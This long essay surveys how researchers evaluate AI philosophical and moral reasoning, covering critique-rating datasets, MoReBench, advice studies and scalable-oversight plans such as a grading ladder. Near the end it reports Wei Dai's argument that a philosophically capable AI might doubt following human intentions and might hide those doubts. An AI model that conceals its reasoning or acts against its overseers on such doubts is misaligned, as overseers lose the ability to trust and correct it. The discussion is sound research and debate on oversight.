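Participants' time costs little compared with the rest of an archive. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, which comes to about £15,750 for 1,500 people. The Policy Institute at King's and its partners received £1 million to run the UK's 2026 round of the World Values Survey with random sampling. The first figure leaves out staff and recruitment, so the two aren't directly comparable, but a good archive will clearly cost more than a few pounds per person.

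As a made-up estimate, two supervised sessions might cost £200 per person, including the interviewer and the transcript. Three hundred people in each of ten countries would then cost £600,000, before recruitment and translation. A tenth of that would cover 300 people in one country. If money is short, it would be better to cut countries or cases than to cut supervision or stop asking for reasons, because later researchers will already have plenty of unexplained verdicts, and they can add countries more easily than they can find out what a participant was thinking in 2027.

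## Grading philosophical arguments when there is no answer key

An archive can show that an AI's conclusion conflicts with what people once thought, but someone still has to judge whether the AI argued for it well. Philosophy teachers routinely judge arguments without knowing which conclusions are true. A teacher who rejects utilitarianism can still give a good mark to an essay defending it, and can fail an essay that argues badly for the teacher's own view. AI researchers want to grade thousands of arguments this way, consistently enough to test or train a model.

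### A dataset of positions and critiques

Cooper and colleagues built their dataset on the idea that arguments are easier to grade than conclusions, especially in context. Each item therefore pairs a position (a text defending some claim) with a critique of it. Raters judge how much the critique weakens the position, usually without having to decide whether the position is true.

The dataset contains 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, on subjects that include ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Most of the positions come from books, blogs, magazines and students' coursework. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

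- Centrality is how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength is how far the critique succeeds in refuting those claims.
- Correctness is the proportion of the critique that is true.
- Clarity is how precisely a careful reader can work out what the critique means.
- Dead weight is the proportion that contributes nothing, such as a complaint about tone.
- Single issue is whether the critique sticks to one problem.
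- The overall rating starts from centrality multiplied by strength, and raters then adjust it for insight, clarity and errors.

One position is that approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like, is a good system, partly because it lets them vote honestly without thinking about tactics. In one critique of this position, a voter likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C. If she is sure that C will lose, she should vote for A alone, which is a tactical choice. One rater gave this critique 0.67 for strength. But the position included other arguments for approval voting, so the same rater gave the critique only 0.5 for centrality. The product of the two scores is about 0.34, and the overall rating was 0.35.

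Raters often couldn't agree on whether a critique was a strong attack on a minor claim or a weak attack on a major one. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare ratings using only the product of the two scales.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers think that nobody can derive a conclusion about what ought to be from premises that are only about what is. One position in the dataset offers a supposed counterexample:

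1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows, and both premises look like plain descriptions, one of what Aunt Dahlia thinks and one of how reliable she is.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall. The word appears there only in a report of what someone believes. A person who thinks nothing is right or wrong could accept that report, just as an atheist can accept that the ancient Greeks believed in Zeus. A better critique is that the "ought" comes from the second premise. If everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, then whenever she believes that someone ought to do something, they ought to do it, and that is a moral claim. The raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

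Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the bad critique 0.9. It noted that the first premise is grammatically a description, which should have led it to the right answer. But it then concluded that the premise contains a hidden moral claim, and praised the critique for spotting a well-known fallacy. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion after little reasoning. Giving models worked examples made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these mistakes. The model may have accepted the bad critique because it resembles what philosophers often rightly say about other arguments of this kind.

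### Turning ratings into an error score

To test a model, Cooper and colleagues ask it to rate the critiques and then compare its order with an expert's. Their main measure, the weighted pairwise ranking error rate, assigns an error to each pair of critiques of the same position. The error is zero if the model puts the two in the same order as the expert, the gap between the expert's two ratings if it reverses them, and half that gap if it rates them equally. They average the errors over all the pairs for each position, then average those results over all positions.

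Suppose experts rate three critiques 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a model rates them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2.

| Pair | Expert ratings | Model ratings | Model's order | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.7 | Wrong | 0.4 |
| First and third | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.2 | Right | 0 |
| Second and third | 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.2 | Right | 0 |

The model's error is 0.4 ÷ 3, or about 0.13. Reversing the whole order would give an error of (0.4 + 0.8 + 0.4) ÷ 3, or about 0.53, and random guessing would average half that, about 0.27.

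The weighting gives small rating differences little effect. Reversing two critiques that an expert rated 0.45 and 0.43 adds only 0.02, and the expert might have reversed them on another day.

Common measures of the distance between the model's ratings and the expert's reward hedging, although distance is the more obvious thing to measure. If experts rated every critique either 0 or 1, a model might be able to tell which was which 80% of the time. Its average squared error would be 0.20 if it answered 0 or 1, but 0.16 if it answered 0.2 or 0.8, although its judgment would be no better. Only a few of the leading models have a lower squared error than they would get by giving every critique the dataset's average rating, a little over 0.3.

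The ranking measure's weakness is different: it ignores how high or low the ratings are. The model in the example would get the same error if it divided all its ratings by ten. This can matter a great deal. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes research that compared ChatGPT's predictions with 940 people's average ratings of 60 situations. The two sets were highly correlated but differed clearly in 52 of the situations. Cooper and colleagues therefore also report a distance measure, which gives half its weight to the overall rating and usually divides the rest among the other scales.

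### How far the experts agree

It would be unfair to expect a model to match experts more closely than they match each other. Six people gave the dataset's 1,458 ratings, but Emery Cooper gave 946 of them, so she is the only rater for at least 439 critiques.

When two raters differed widely on a critique, they discussed it. A rater who had overlooked something could add a new rating, and the old one stayed on record. Cooper also rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the best models. This could have pulled her ratings towards those of the models being tested, though in a separate trial she felt the rechecking itself helped much more than seeing the models' assessments.

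Caspar Oesterheld and Cooper both rated 209 of the critiques. On the distance measure, his ratings differed from her first ratings by an average of 0.139, while GPT-5's differed by 0.208 on the same critiques. Two other raters had average differences of 0.151 and 0.159, also clearly below GPT-5's.

In a further test, four people rated the same 52 critiques without seeing each other's ratings, and two more rated some of them. The raters then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences. Their average distances from the group's final ratings ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards, when only three large disagreements remained. The raters had instructions to change their minds only for reasons to do with the arguments, but colleagues who talk for that long may converge anyway. It is more encouraging that raters who disagreed about whether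 a critique's conclusion was correct still largely agreed on how strong the critique was, as the dataset's central idea predicts.

One of the three remaining disagreements was over a critique of the position that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique is that it would be odd to call someone born without legs free to walk, but someone whose government removed their legs at birth unfree to walk. Overall ratings of this critique ran from 0.35 to 0.78. More context wouldn't have helped much, because the rating depends on how compelling a rater finds the comparison. Cooper and colleagues found that such differences in intuition caused far less disagreement than differences in how people read the texts, though they allow that the results might have differed with other raters. Ethics relies heavily on comparisons like this one, so experts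 may agree less about ethics than about the dataset as a whole.

### How models scored in 2025

The table gives some of the ranking errors that Cooper and colleagues published in September 2025.

| Model | Ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random guessing | 0.173 |

The margins of error are about 0.02, so the order of the top three could be due to chance. GPT-5 got about 23% of the weighted comparisons wrong, compared with an average of 50% for random guessing.

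These models are all out of date, and nobody seems to have published scores for their successors on this dataset. GPT-5 was fairly close to the experts, so today's best models may well have caught up. If they have, the dataset can no longer show which of them is best. Cooper and colleagues expected this problem and planned to add harder arguments and more double-checked ratings.

The nearest recent evidence comes from law. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three law-trained annotators to classify 220 opinions from US Supreme Court cases on 14 questions, such as whether the opinion leans towards natural law or legal positivism. Pairs of annotators gave the same answer 69% of the time. Leading models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, agreed with the annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. So 2026 models can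 recognise a philosophical position about as well as trained people can. But it is easier to recognise that a judge relies on moral principle than to assess how well the judge does so.

Cooper and colleagues also found that generating extended reasoning before answering mostly didn't help models do better. Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, and most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers' best guess is that developers train this ability mainly on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy.

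The prompt may be part of the explanation. It told every model to think step by step, so the comparison was between some reasoning and more reasoning. In tests on *ArgBench* (2026), a collection of 46 tasks about arguments, judging an argument's quality was the hardest skill for models, and the best method for that skill was step-by-step prompting. Both results make sense if a little reasoning helps but a lot more adds hardly anything. Models trained since 2025 may also make better use of the extra reasoning.

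A good score doesn't prove good judgment, as Cooper and colleagues warn. Model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, while long ones by the research team are almost always strong, so a program that could only tell human prose from machine prose would probably beat random guessing.

### Checklists for moral reasoning

In *MoReBench* (2025), by contrast, experts decide beforehand what a good answer should contain. It has 1,000 moral scenarios, including one in which a friend has cooked an unappetising meal as a kindness and the user wonders whether to force it down. For each scenario, one of 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria and a second expert reviewed them, for a total of 23,018 criteria. One criterion for the meal might be that the answer considers how the friend would feel on discovering a polite lie. Each criterion has a weight from 3 (critically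 important) to −3 (critically harmful), and a language model checks whether an answer meets each one.

Checklists could easily favour whatever conclusion their writers preferred. To test this, the researchers had experts write short essays on 30 of the scenarios, with one group defending one choice and another defending the opposite. The two sets of high-quality essays averaged almost the same score, 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. So a checklist can reward good reasoning without rewarding a particular verdict. The scores also suggest that the checklists cover more than a good 500-word essay usually does.

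The researchers then graded the reasoning that 14 models produced before answering. The models met roughly 80% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but fewer than half of those about weighing considerations against each other. In all five model families that came in several sizes, a smaller model outscored the largest one, apparently because smaller models wrote out more of their reasoning and so had more chances to meet a criterion. A second version of the score penalises length, halving the score of a model whose answers average 2,000 characters. Under this version, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families.

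Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the original scores were unfairly low. Under MoReBench's instructions, each criterion should describe something most good answers would include, but Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the criteria they checked were too specific. After two AI models rewrote those criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

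Some of that rise was bound to happen, because more general criteria are easier to meet. In the new scores, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, got 89.0, and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the best available in early 2026, got 90.2. It seems much more likely that the checklists mostly test whether an answer mentions the right things than that moral reasoning takes very little ability. Zhu and Lazar themselves think that the method can't test whether an argument is logically sound and coherent. They add that, without scores for people doing the same task, nobody can say whether meeting 60% of the criteria is good or bad.

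### Chatbots against an ethicist

Other researchers ask people which advice is better. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) found that 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above human ones when they didn't know which was which. But the human evaluations came from undergraduates, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that participants preferred GPT-4's evaluations because of their style.

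Later studies used a stronger human comparison, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared his advice with GPT-4o's in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas and judged GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

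Those raters were members of the public, who might miss a subtle mistake. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, therefore added business students and a panel of academics and clergy. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that style would matter less, and hid the source of each answer. Ratings of usefulness showed no clear difference between GPT-4's answers and Appiah's. When people had to choose between the two, they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The academics and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so the group could easily prefer either source.

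A second experiment, with 642 people, shows that the choice of adviser depends on more than the advice. Before reading any advice, people chose a human adviser 72.6% of the time. That fell to 53.2% when they read both answers with the sources labelled, and to 46.3% when they read them without labels. The advice was the same in both cases, so the label accounted for about seven points of the preference for Appiah.

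These studies measure whether people find advice useful or convincing, which is relevant to whether they will accept it. But people can find an adviser convincing even when they suspect it is often wrong. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated AI advisers of mixed helpfulness 5.3 out of 7 for persuasiveness and helpful human advisers 4.5, even though they thought the AI advisers had been wrong more often.

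### Arguments with planted flaws

Researchers can create a limited answer key by planting errors in arguments. Gabriel Recchia suggests this in *Should we just be building more datasets?*, one of the winning essays in the competition on automating philosophy. Researchers would start with arguments they know to be correct and ask a language model to insert subtle errors, so that each argument seems to support a false conclusion. They would keep the arguments that fool the model. Graders would then know where the flaw is when they assess the model's later attempts to find it.

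Planting mistakes could work for some moral arguments. In the argument against farming salmon in crowded pens, a researcher could change the conclusion to "buying the salmon is wrong" without adding any premise about whether buying leads to more farming. People who disagree about how much salmon matter can still agree that the new argument has a gap. It is much harder to plant a mistake about how much weight a promise deserves, because experts may not agree that it is a mistake.

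Recchia also wants models to learn to spot arguments that mislead by leaving out facts, and to notice when small errors have added up even though no single step looks wrong. In algebra, if you put your value for *x* back into the equation and the two sides don't match, you know there is a mistake somewhere. The nearest equivalent in ethics is to test a principle on a case people feel sure about, such as the surgeon's. But a committed utilitarian may accept that the surgeon should kill the healthy patient, whereas nobody accepts a solution that doesn't satisfy the equation.

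Recchia leaves open whether a model that learns to find errors in mathematics would get better at finding them in philosophy. If not, people need to know before relying on models to criticise their philosophical work. The disappointing results for extended reasoning are a small reason for doubt. Recchia has since helped build a dataset of annotated errors, but Cooper and colleagues describe it as covering fields with uncontroversial answers, such as programming. Recchia also worries that training on some of this material might improve a model's general planning ability and so make it more dangerous.

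Linh Chi Nguyen, who judged the competition and also rated critiques for Cooper and colleagues, liked the proposal's simplicity. But in the comments that AI Impacts published, Nguyen wrote that success would depend largely on exactly what went into the data, and that anyone carrying out the proposal would have to work this out almost from scratch.

### Scoring well without reasoning well

Each kind of test measures something different, and a model could do well on any of them for the wrong reasons.

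| Test | What it mainly measures | How a model could do well without reasoning well |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques rated by experts | Agreement with a few experts | Guess from the style who wrote each critique |
| Checklists such as *MoReBench* | Coverage of what experts think matters | List every consideration that anyone might raise |
| Advice compared with an ethicist's | Persuasiveness | Write warmly and fluently |
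| Planted flaws | Ability to find gaps, including invalid steps | Learn what inserted sentences tend to look like |

Some tests need no answer key because they check whether a model's answers change for no good reason. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral dilemmas were highly sensitive to whether the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". The right answer can't depend on the labels, so a model that fails such a test is flawed, though a model could pass by giving the same bad answer every time.

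Tests of whether a model keeps its position when challenged are harder to interpret. In *Beyond Social Pressure*, Au and Noronha (2026) wrote 90 questions that use philosophical arguments to unsettle a model. In one, the model first has the chance to affirm a stable commitment to avoiding harm, and then a user cites Daniel Dennett's theory of consciousness to argue that no such commitment exists. Models gave way at least partly on 23% to 87% of the questions, depending on the model and its settings. But a model that never changed its position would get a perfect score, even though some philosophical arguments should make a thoughtful person less certain. Two human annotators also agreed only 70% of the time on whether a model had given way.

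The two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument suggest a better kind of test item. They open with almost the same words, and both claim to have found a hidden "ought", but only one finds it in the right place. Researchers could write many more such pairs, match them for length and style, and keep some private, as MoReBench does with half of its scenarios. A model would then have to follow the argument to tell the two critiques apart. The raters should include people from rival schools of moral philosophy, so that a high rating doesn't depend on one school's intuitions. At ten minutes a rating, three people could each rate both critiques in 500 pairs in about 500 combined hours.

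## Judging AI philosophy that surpasses its human judges

Experts can rate arguments and plant flaws in them only as long as they can recognize the flaws themselves. Zhu and Lazar conclude in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that models already identify and weigh moral considerations at least as well as human experts, although their evidence is much stronger for identifying than for weighing. Clay wants Pensatura to go further, with a depth and speed that no team of philosophers could sustain.

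The amount of work also makes it hard to judge. Clay expects Pensatura's 2 billion tokens a day to grow to hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, today's volume is 1.5 billion words a day. Reading that much would take 12,500 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours. Nobody needs to read most of it, but any part of it could contain a mistake.

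Scalable oversight refers to methods for weaker judges to supervise work they could not have produced. It is easiest where success is obvious. A poor chess player can still see which of two grandmasters was checkmated, and software can check a formal mathematical proof that few people understand. Ethics has no comparable test, so Clay is asking philosophers to work out what would count as success for a system like Pensatura.

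### An essay competition for AI

One way to start is to have good philosophers read whole essays. Weinberg lists two recent efforts to test AI's ability to produce philosophical research: a study that Daily Nous covered in September 2026 and the AI Philosophy Competition. The competition is meant to gauge what AI can do in philosophy "in a way transparent to the philosophical community", as Weinberg quotes it.

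Each entrant could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by October 31, 2026. AI had to write most of each essay, but people could give some guidance. Entrants had to explain in a methodology report how they produced each essay. The organisers have named 12 judges so far, including specialists in ethics, consciousness and the theory of rational belief. The prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, with another $5,000 for creative methods.

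The methodology reports may be more useful than the ranking. If the winning essay came from a single prompt, AI needs little help to write good philosophy, but if the entrant chose it from 200 drafts, much of its quality came from the entrant's own taste. One reader of the announcement predicted that the winning methods would mostly compensate for weaknesses that AI companies will soon fix, but hoped for methods that would still make a difference in five years.

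The AI agent Clips, whose essay couldn't enter without a human custodian, made a related point about selection. According to its note, it wrote the essay in one session with no premises from a person. It told Weinberg that the competition would show only what an AI does "when a human vouches". Weinberg wondered whether the exchange was a prank, but the point is fair. People will mostly have submitted essays they thought were good, so the results will show roughly how good AI philosophy can be after human selection, but will show much less about the typical essay.

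The competition also has no human-written essays for comparison, and every judge knows that AI wrote the entries. This could matter most for the best entries, because an essay with an idea beyond its judges will probably baffle them at first. Schwitzgebel argues, in the passage that Daily Nous quotes, that expert authorship is itself evidence of quality. If so, a judge may work hard at a baffling page by a famous philosopher but give up on the same page by a model. A later competition could include essays by people and hide who wrote each one.

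### Standards that rise as AI improves

Meng and colleagues hid authorship from the 16 philosophy scholars and students in their three-year study. The participants' ratings of AI rose every year and ended above their ratings of the professors. But in interviews over the same period, they first resisted AI, then accepted it as a tool, and finally questioned whether it could think philosophically at all.

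Participants increasingly recognised AI's competence while narrowing what they regarded as real philosophy. In their preprint, Meng and colleagues emphasise that participants found AI lacking in originality. In the version published in 2026, they add that the same people credited AI with originality when they didn't know what they were rating, and they describe the mismatch as a failure by participants to update their expectations.

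Weinberg suspects some defensiveness, but the researchers offer a kinder explanation, that the study made participants think harder about what they value in philosophy, such as bodily experience and a willingness to question one's own concepts. A judge who requires bodily experience has decided against a language model's essay before reading it, since no essay could show that the model has a body. But a judge can look in the text for a willingness to question one's own concepts.

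Judges should therefore write down what would count as success before they see any entries. They may have good reasons to raise the standard later, because people often notice what fluent writing lacks only after reading a lot of it. But they should then apply the new standard to human work too. If the professors' answers also fail, the judges have learned about the standard rather than about AI.

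A written standard would also help when an AI reaches a conclusion that its judges dislike. A reader replying to Bentham's Bulldog predicted that AI far smarter than any human will deny that there are objective moral truths, and that philosophers who believe in them will refuse to accept that conclusion. They might be right to refuse, but if they had said in 2026 what kind of argument would change their minds, others could check whether the AI had produced one.

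### The ladder

Bentham's Bulldog proposes a way for human judges to supervise AI that is much better at philosophy than they are:

1. Philosophers design tests and grade a model on how well it reasons.
2. Developers train the model to get better grades, until it is somewhat better than most philosophers.
3. That model grades the next one, which developers train in the same way.
4. Each new model then grades its successor.

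The plan assumes that recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it. Many people can tell that Derek Parfit was an exceptional philosopher, though they couldn't have written his books. The graders would mark the reasoning and mostly ignore the conclusion, unless it is so absurd that the reasoning must contain a mistake.

The Parfit example is weaker than it looks, because readers today know how other philosophers responded to his work over several decades, and this greatly helps them see that it is good. A grader on the ladder would be more like a reader who doesn't know who wrote the work or what other philosophers thought of it. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be surprising if people's ability to recognise better philosophy stopped abruptly at some level. But that ability could also fade gradually, and then nobody would notice when the grades stopped being a useful measure of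 quality.

Some evidence suggests that AI graders have trouble distinguishing among the best work. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three models' reviews with human ones for 300 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none reproduced the difference in human ratings between papers accepted as posters and those chosen for talks. The comparison favored the human reviewers, because their ratings helped decide which papers got talks. Still, a ladder needs graders who can tell excellent work from good work, and these models used a narrower part of the rating scale than people did.

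Graders may also reward writing that merely looks like good analysis. *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026) examined AI judges that rate peer reviews. The judges passed 33 of 35 tests in which the reviews had matching form, so they weren't responding to form alone. Yet length and venue explained 74% of the raw gap between the scores given to AI and human reviews. The judges didn't see the papers under review, so their scores can't be used to tell whether any criticism was correct.

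In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested recent models on tasks drawn from its own work and found that, in research tasks, the models preferred their own output to better human work. This is the most worrying finding for the ladder. If a model favours writing like its own, it will train its successor to resemble it, and grades will rise from one model to the next even if the philosophy doesn't improve. The bias may be different in philosophy, and smaller when a model grades essays from another company's model. But Epoch AI could still have people grade the models' work, which nobody could do reliably high on the ladder.

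Small risks also add up over many steps. Suppose each model has a 90% chance of training a successor that really is better, and the steps are independent. The chance that every step succeeds is then 59% over five steps and 35% over ten. In practice the failures would probably be linked, since a grader with poor judgment passes it on to the model it trains.

People can reduce this risk by continuing to test every model themselves on arguments whose flaws they already know, such as the pair of critiques about Aunt Dahlia. A model that can't tell those two apart shouldn't grade anything. They can also use debate, another method of scalable oversight, in which two models argue opposite sides and a person decides which side won. The person only needs to follow the step in dispute. Debate works if it is easier to expose a bad step than to hide one, which is plausible for a missing premise but less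 plausible for a misjudgment about how much a promise matters.

### Carl Shulman's plan

The ladder relies on judges at every step. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, has a plan that relies more on questions with checkable answers. Bentham's Bulldog, who describes it, thinks it may be the most promising plan of all:

1. Developers train several superintelligent AIs to follow different "epistemic constitutions", or sets of rules about how to reason.
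2. They test the AIs on questions in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, where people can find out who was right.
3. They ask the most successful AIs the questions that nobody can check.

Constitutions might differ in whether they give more weight to judgments about particular cases or to general principles, and in how strongly they favor a simple theory over one that fits the data more closely.

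Suppose one AI gives a lot of weight to judgments about particular cases, and another prefers simple principles even if it has to dismiss some of those judgments. The second AI does better at physics and forecasting. Asked whether a surgeon should kill a healthy young man to save more lives, it says yes, because always saving the most lives is the simplest principle. Its success in physics is a reason to accept this answer only if simplicity is as good a guide in ethics as in physics. In physics, a theory that is too simple eventually makes a false prediction, so an AI can learn how much to favor simplicity. Moral theories make no predictions of that kind, so an AI can't learn this about ethics in the same way.

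Even a perfect set of rules might not be enough. Two AIs could reason in the same way, do equally well at physics and still disagree about how much a promise matters, because they started with different moral intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this, but replies that superintelligent AI would probably lack common human biases, such as our failure to feel the difference between a thousand deaths and a million. That would remove some errors, but it wouldn't settle the disagreement about promises, because we don't know which starting intuition is the biased one.

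People can test part of the plan long before superintelligence. They could give one current model several sets of reasoning rules, choose the set that performs best in mathematics and forecasting, and then check whether it also performs best in a field they had left out, such as predicting what newly opened historical archives contain. If a different set performs best in each field, there is little reason to expect the chosen set to be good at ethics.

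Leaving out a field within philosophy would be better still. Strohmaier thinks AI is most promising where verification is possible, and names decision theory, formal epistemology (the mathematical study of rational belief) and some axiomatic metaphysics. Success in these fields would be closer to ethics than success in physics, but they are also the parts of philosophy most like mathematics. For the rest of philosophy, Strohmaier expects AI to help establish which positions can reach a rational equilibrium, and there may be several.

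### Agreement among models

If several models trained in different ways reach the same answer, that may be because the answer is true. Bentham's Bulldog suggests using this check with the ladder and Shulman's plan, and trusting AI only on questions where the models agree.

Agreement among models is much stronger evidence when they make their mistakes independently. Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 70% chance of being right. If their mistakes are independent and all three agree, the chance that they are right is 0.343 ÷ (0.343 + 0.027), or about 93%. Now suppose that half the time all three repeat an opinion common in their training text, and that this opinion is also right 70% of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are right falls to about 76%, which is hardly better than asking one model.

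Current models are far from independent. They learn from much of the same writing, and in *DeliberationBench* six models from six companies moved people's political opinions in very similar ways. The philosopher David Freeborn has put various models through the 2020 PhilPapers survey, according to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* This is an easy way to look for agreement, but the survey's results were public long before companies trained today's models. If every model favoured throwing the switch in the trolley problem, as 63% of the philosophers did, they might only be repeating the majority view.

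Agreement among AI models would be more impressive on an answer that few human authors have defended. To get such agreement, developers would need to train models on different texts and with different ideas of good reasoning, which would be expensive. All the texts would still come from people, who may share some mistakes.

The models might also never agree. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ideal Kantian philosopher may be neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian, in which case greater skill would only produce better arguments on both sides. It would still help someone deciding whether to buy salmon to learn that the answer depends on a choice that no amount of AI research is likely to make for them.

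### Rediscovering old advances

Philosophy does have some advances that nearly everyone accepts, and a model that has never read about them could try to make them again. Luo and colleagues' model, trained only on text from before 1913, and Talkie, whose texts end in 1930, show that developers can build such models. The test would go like this:

1. Developers train a model only on text from before a certain date.
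2. They give it a problem on which philosophers later made progress, without hinting at the answer.
3. Judges who know the later work decide whether the model has found it.
4. Developers use the most successful training methods and reasoning rules on a model with modern texts.

Many philosophers once thought that knowledge was true belief with a good justification. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with counterexamples. In a simpler counterexample, you look at a stopped clock at a moment when it happens to be right. You have a true belief about the time and a good reason for it, but you don't know what time it is. Most people can see that this case works once someone has described it, even if they aren't as clever as the person who thought of it, so such cases make good test items.

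One example from ethics is the "repugnant conclusion", which Parfit made famous in 1984: if more total happiness is always better, an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. But J. M. E. McTaggart had described the same implication in 1927 and remarked that some moralists would find it repugnant. Talkie's training data might therefore include McTaggart's version, while the data of a model whose texts end in 1913 could not. Whoever runs the test has to search for early versions of each advance, and check the training data for modern introductions or notes added to old books.

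Hindsight could also bias the results. A judge who knows Gettier's paper may read its argument into a vague remark about lucky guesses. To prevent this, judges could grade the model's answers mixed with passages by authors of the period who missed the point, without knowing which are which.

The test assumes that later philosophers were right. That is safe when they found a counterexample, which readers can check for themselves, or showed that a theory has a certain implication. It is much less safe when theories simply gained or lost popularity. A model trained only on old text will also be weaker than a current one, because there is far less old text than new, so its failure wouldn't prove much. Its success would be more informative, and would give Shulman's plan a checkable field within philosophy, which it badly needs.

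### Does training for alignment suppress doubt?

Wei Dai has an argument that would undermine several of these plans. Nobody has settled what values are or whether there are objective moral truths, so an AI that is good at philosophy should be uncertain about both. Some of the views it can't rule out imply that doing what people want is sometimes wrong, so it should have some doubt about whether to follow human intentions. But developers train models to follow those intentions reliably, and this training may suppress the reasoning that leads to doubt.

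Dai expects the damage to take one of several forms. An AI might become convinced that there are no objective moral truths, because that view fits best with doing what people want. It might profess uncertainty about ethics in general but never apply it to its own values. Or it might keep its doubts but hide them. Dai had only recently thought of the argument and was unsure how much weight to give it.

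One person replied that developers could have one system do philosophical research without acting on it, and have others carry out instructions. This seems sensible, though the same person admitted that some version of the conflict might remain. The research system would still come from a company that trains its models to avoid certain conclusions, and people would still have to decide which of its findings to use.

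Cooper and colleagues had a similar worry, that safety training could make models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas. They found no sign of this. Newer and larger models were generally better at rating critiques, as one would expect if safety training did little harm. But a model can rate a critique of approval voting without questioning its own values, so this is weak evidence against Dai. A better test would compare the same model before and after alignment training on two sets of critiques, one attacking the view that AI should obey people and the other attacking views that no developer cares about. If training made the model worse at judging only the first set, Dai would probably be right. Outsiders usually can't run this test because companies rarely release the earlier version.

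If Dai is right, agreement among models loses most of its value on questions about what AI should want, because every large developer trains for something similar. A grader on the ladder would mark down a successor for sensible doubts. Shulman's plan wouldn't reveal the fault either, because an AI can forecast elections well without wondering whether it should obey. A model trained on old texts might avoid the problem if its developers didn't also train it to behave like a modern assistant.

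### What judges need to have ready

None of these plans needs superintelligence to begin, but each requires people to prepare material and keep it away from the models.

| Plan | What people should prepare | What would spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder | Private arguments of known quality, with a good number of excellent ones, rated by philosophers from rival schools | Models train on the ratings, or the judges rely on AI to produce them |
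| Shulman's plan | Several written sets of reasoning rules, and questions whose answers will become known later | People choose the winning rules after seeing what they imply about ethics |
| Agreement among models | Precise questions, with a note of which answer the existing literature favours | The models share their training texts, or nobody records what they were |
| Rediscovery | A list of accepted advances with their earliest known versions, and carefully dated texts | Later writing gets into the training texts |

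Excellent arguments will probably be the hardest to get. Philosophers can easily write bad critiques or plant a flaw in a good one, but arguments better than nearly everything in print are rare by definition, and the famous ones are usually in models' training data. Philosophers could contribute unpublished work, or rate each other's new papers before they appear online.

The competition's judges could also record their reasons along with the ranking and note which passages they couldn't follow. If someone shows in 2030 that one of those passages contained a good argument, people will have a clear case of human judges missing something and can test whether a proposed AI grader would have caught it.

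## What AI-assisted mathematics shows and where the comparison fails

In mathematics, AI has already produced work that people can trust but can't yet follow. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how often prime numbers occur. He had found it with Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper in English. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the people who checked the proof said they had full confidence in it but were still looking forward to learning what its new ideas were.

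Moral philosophers can check some of AI's arguments this way. But the check only establishes that a conclusion follows from its premises, and in ethics people mostly disagree about the premises.

### What mathematicians had ready

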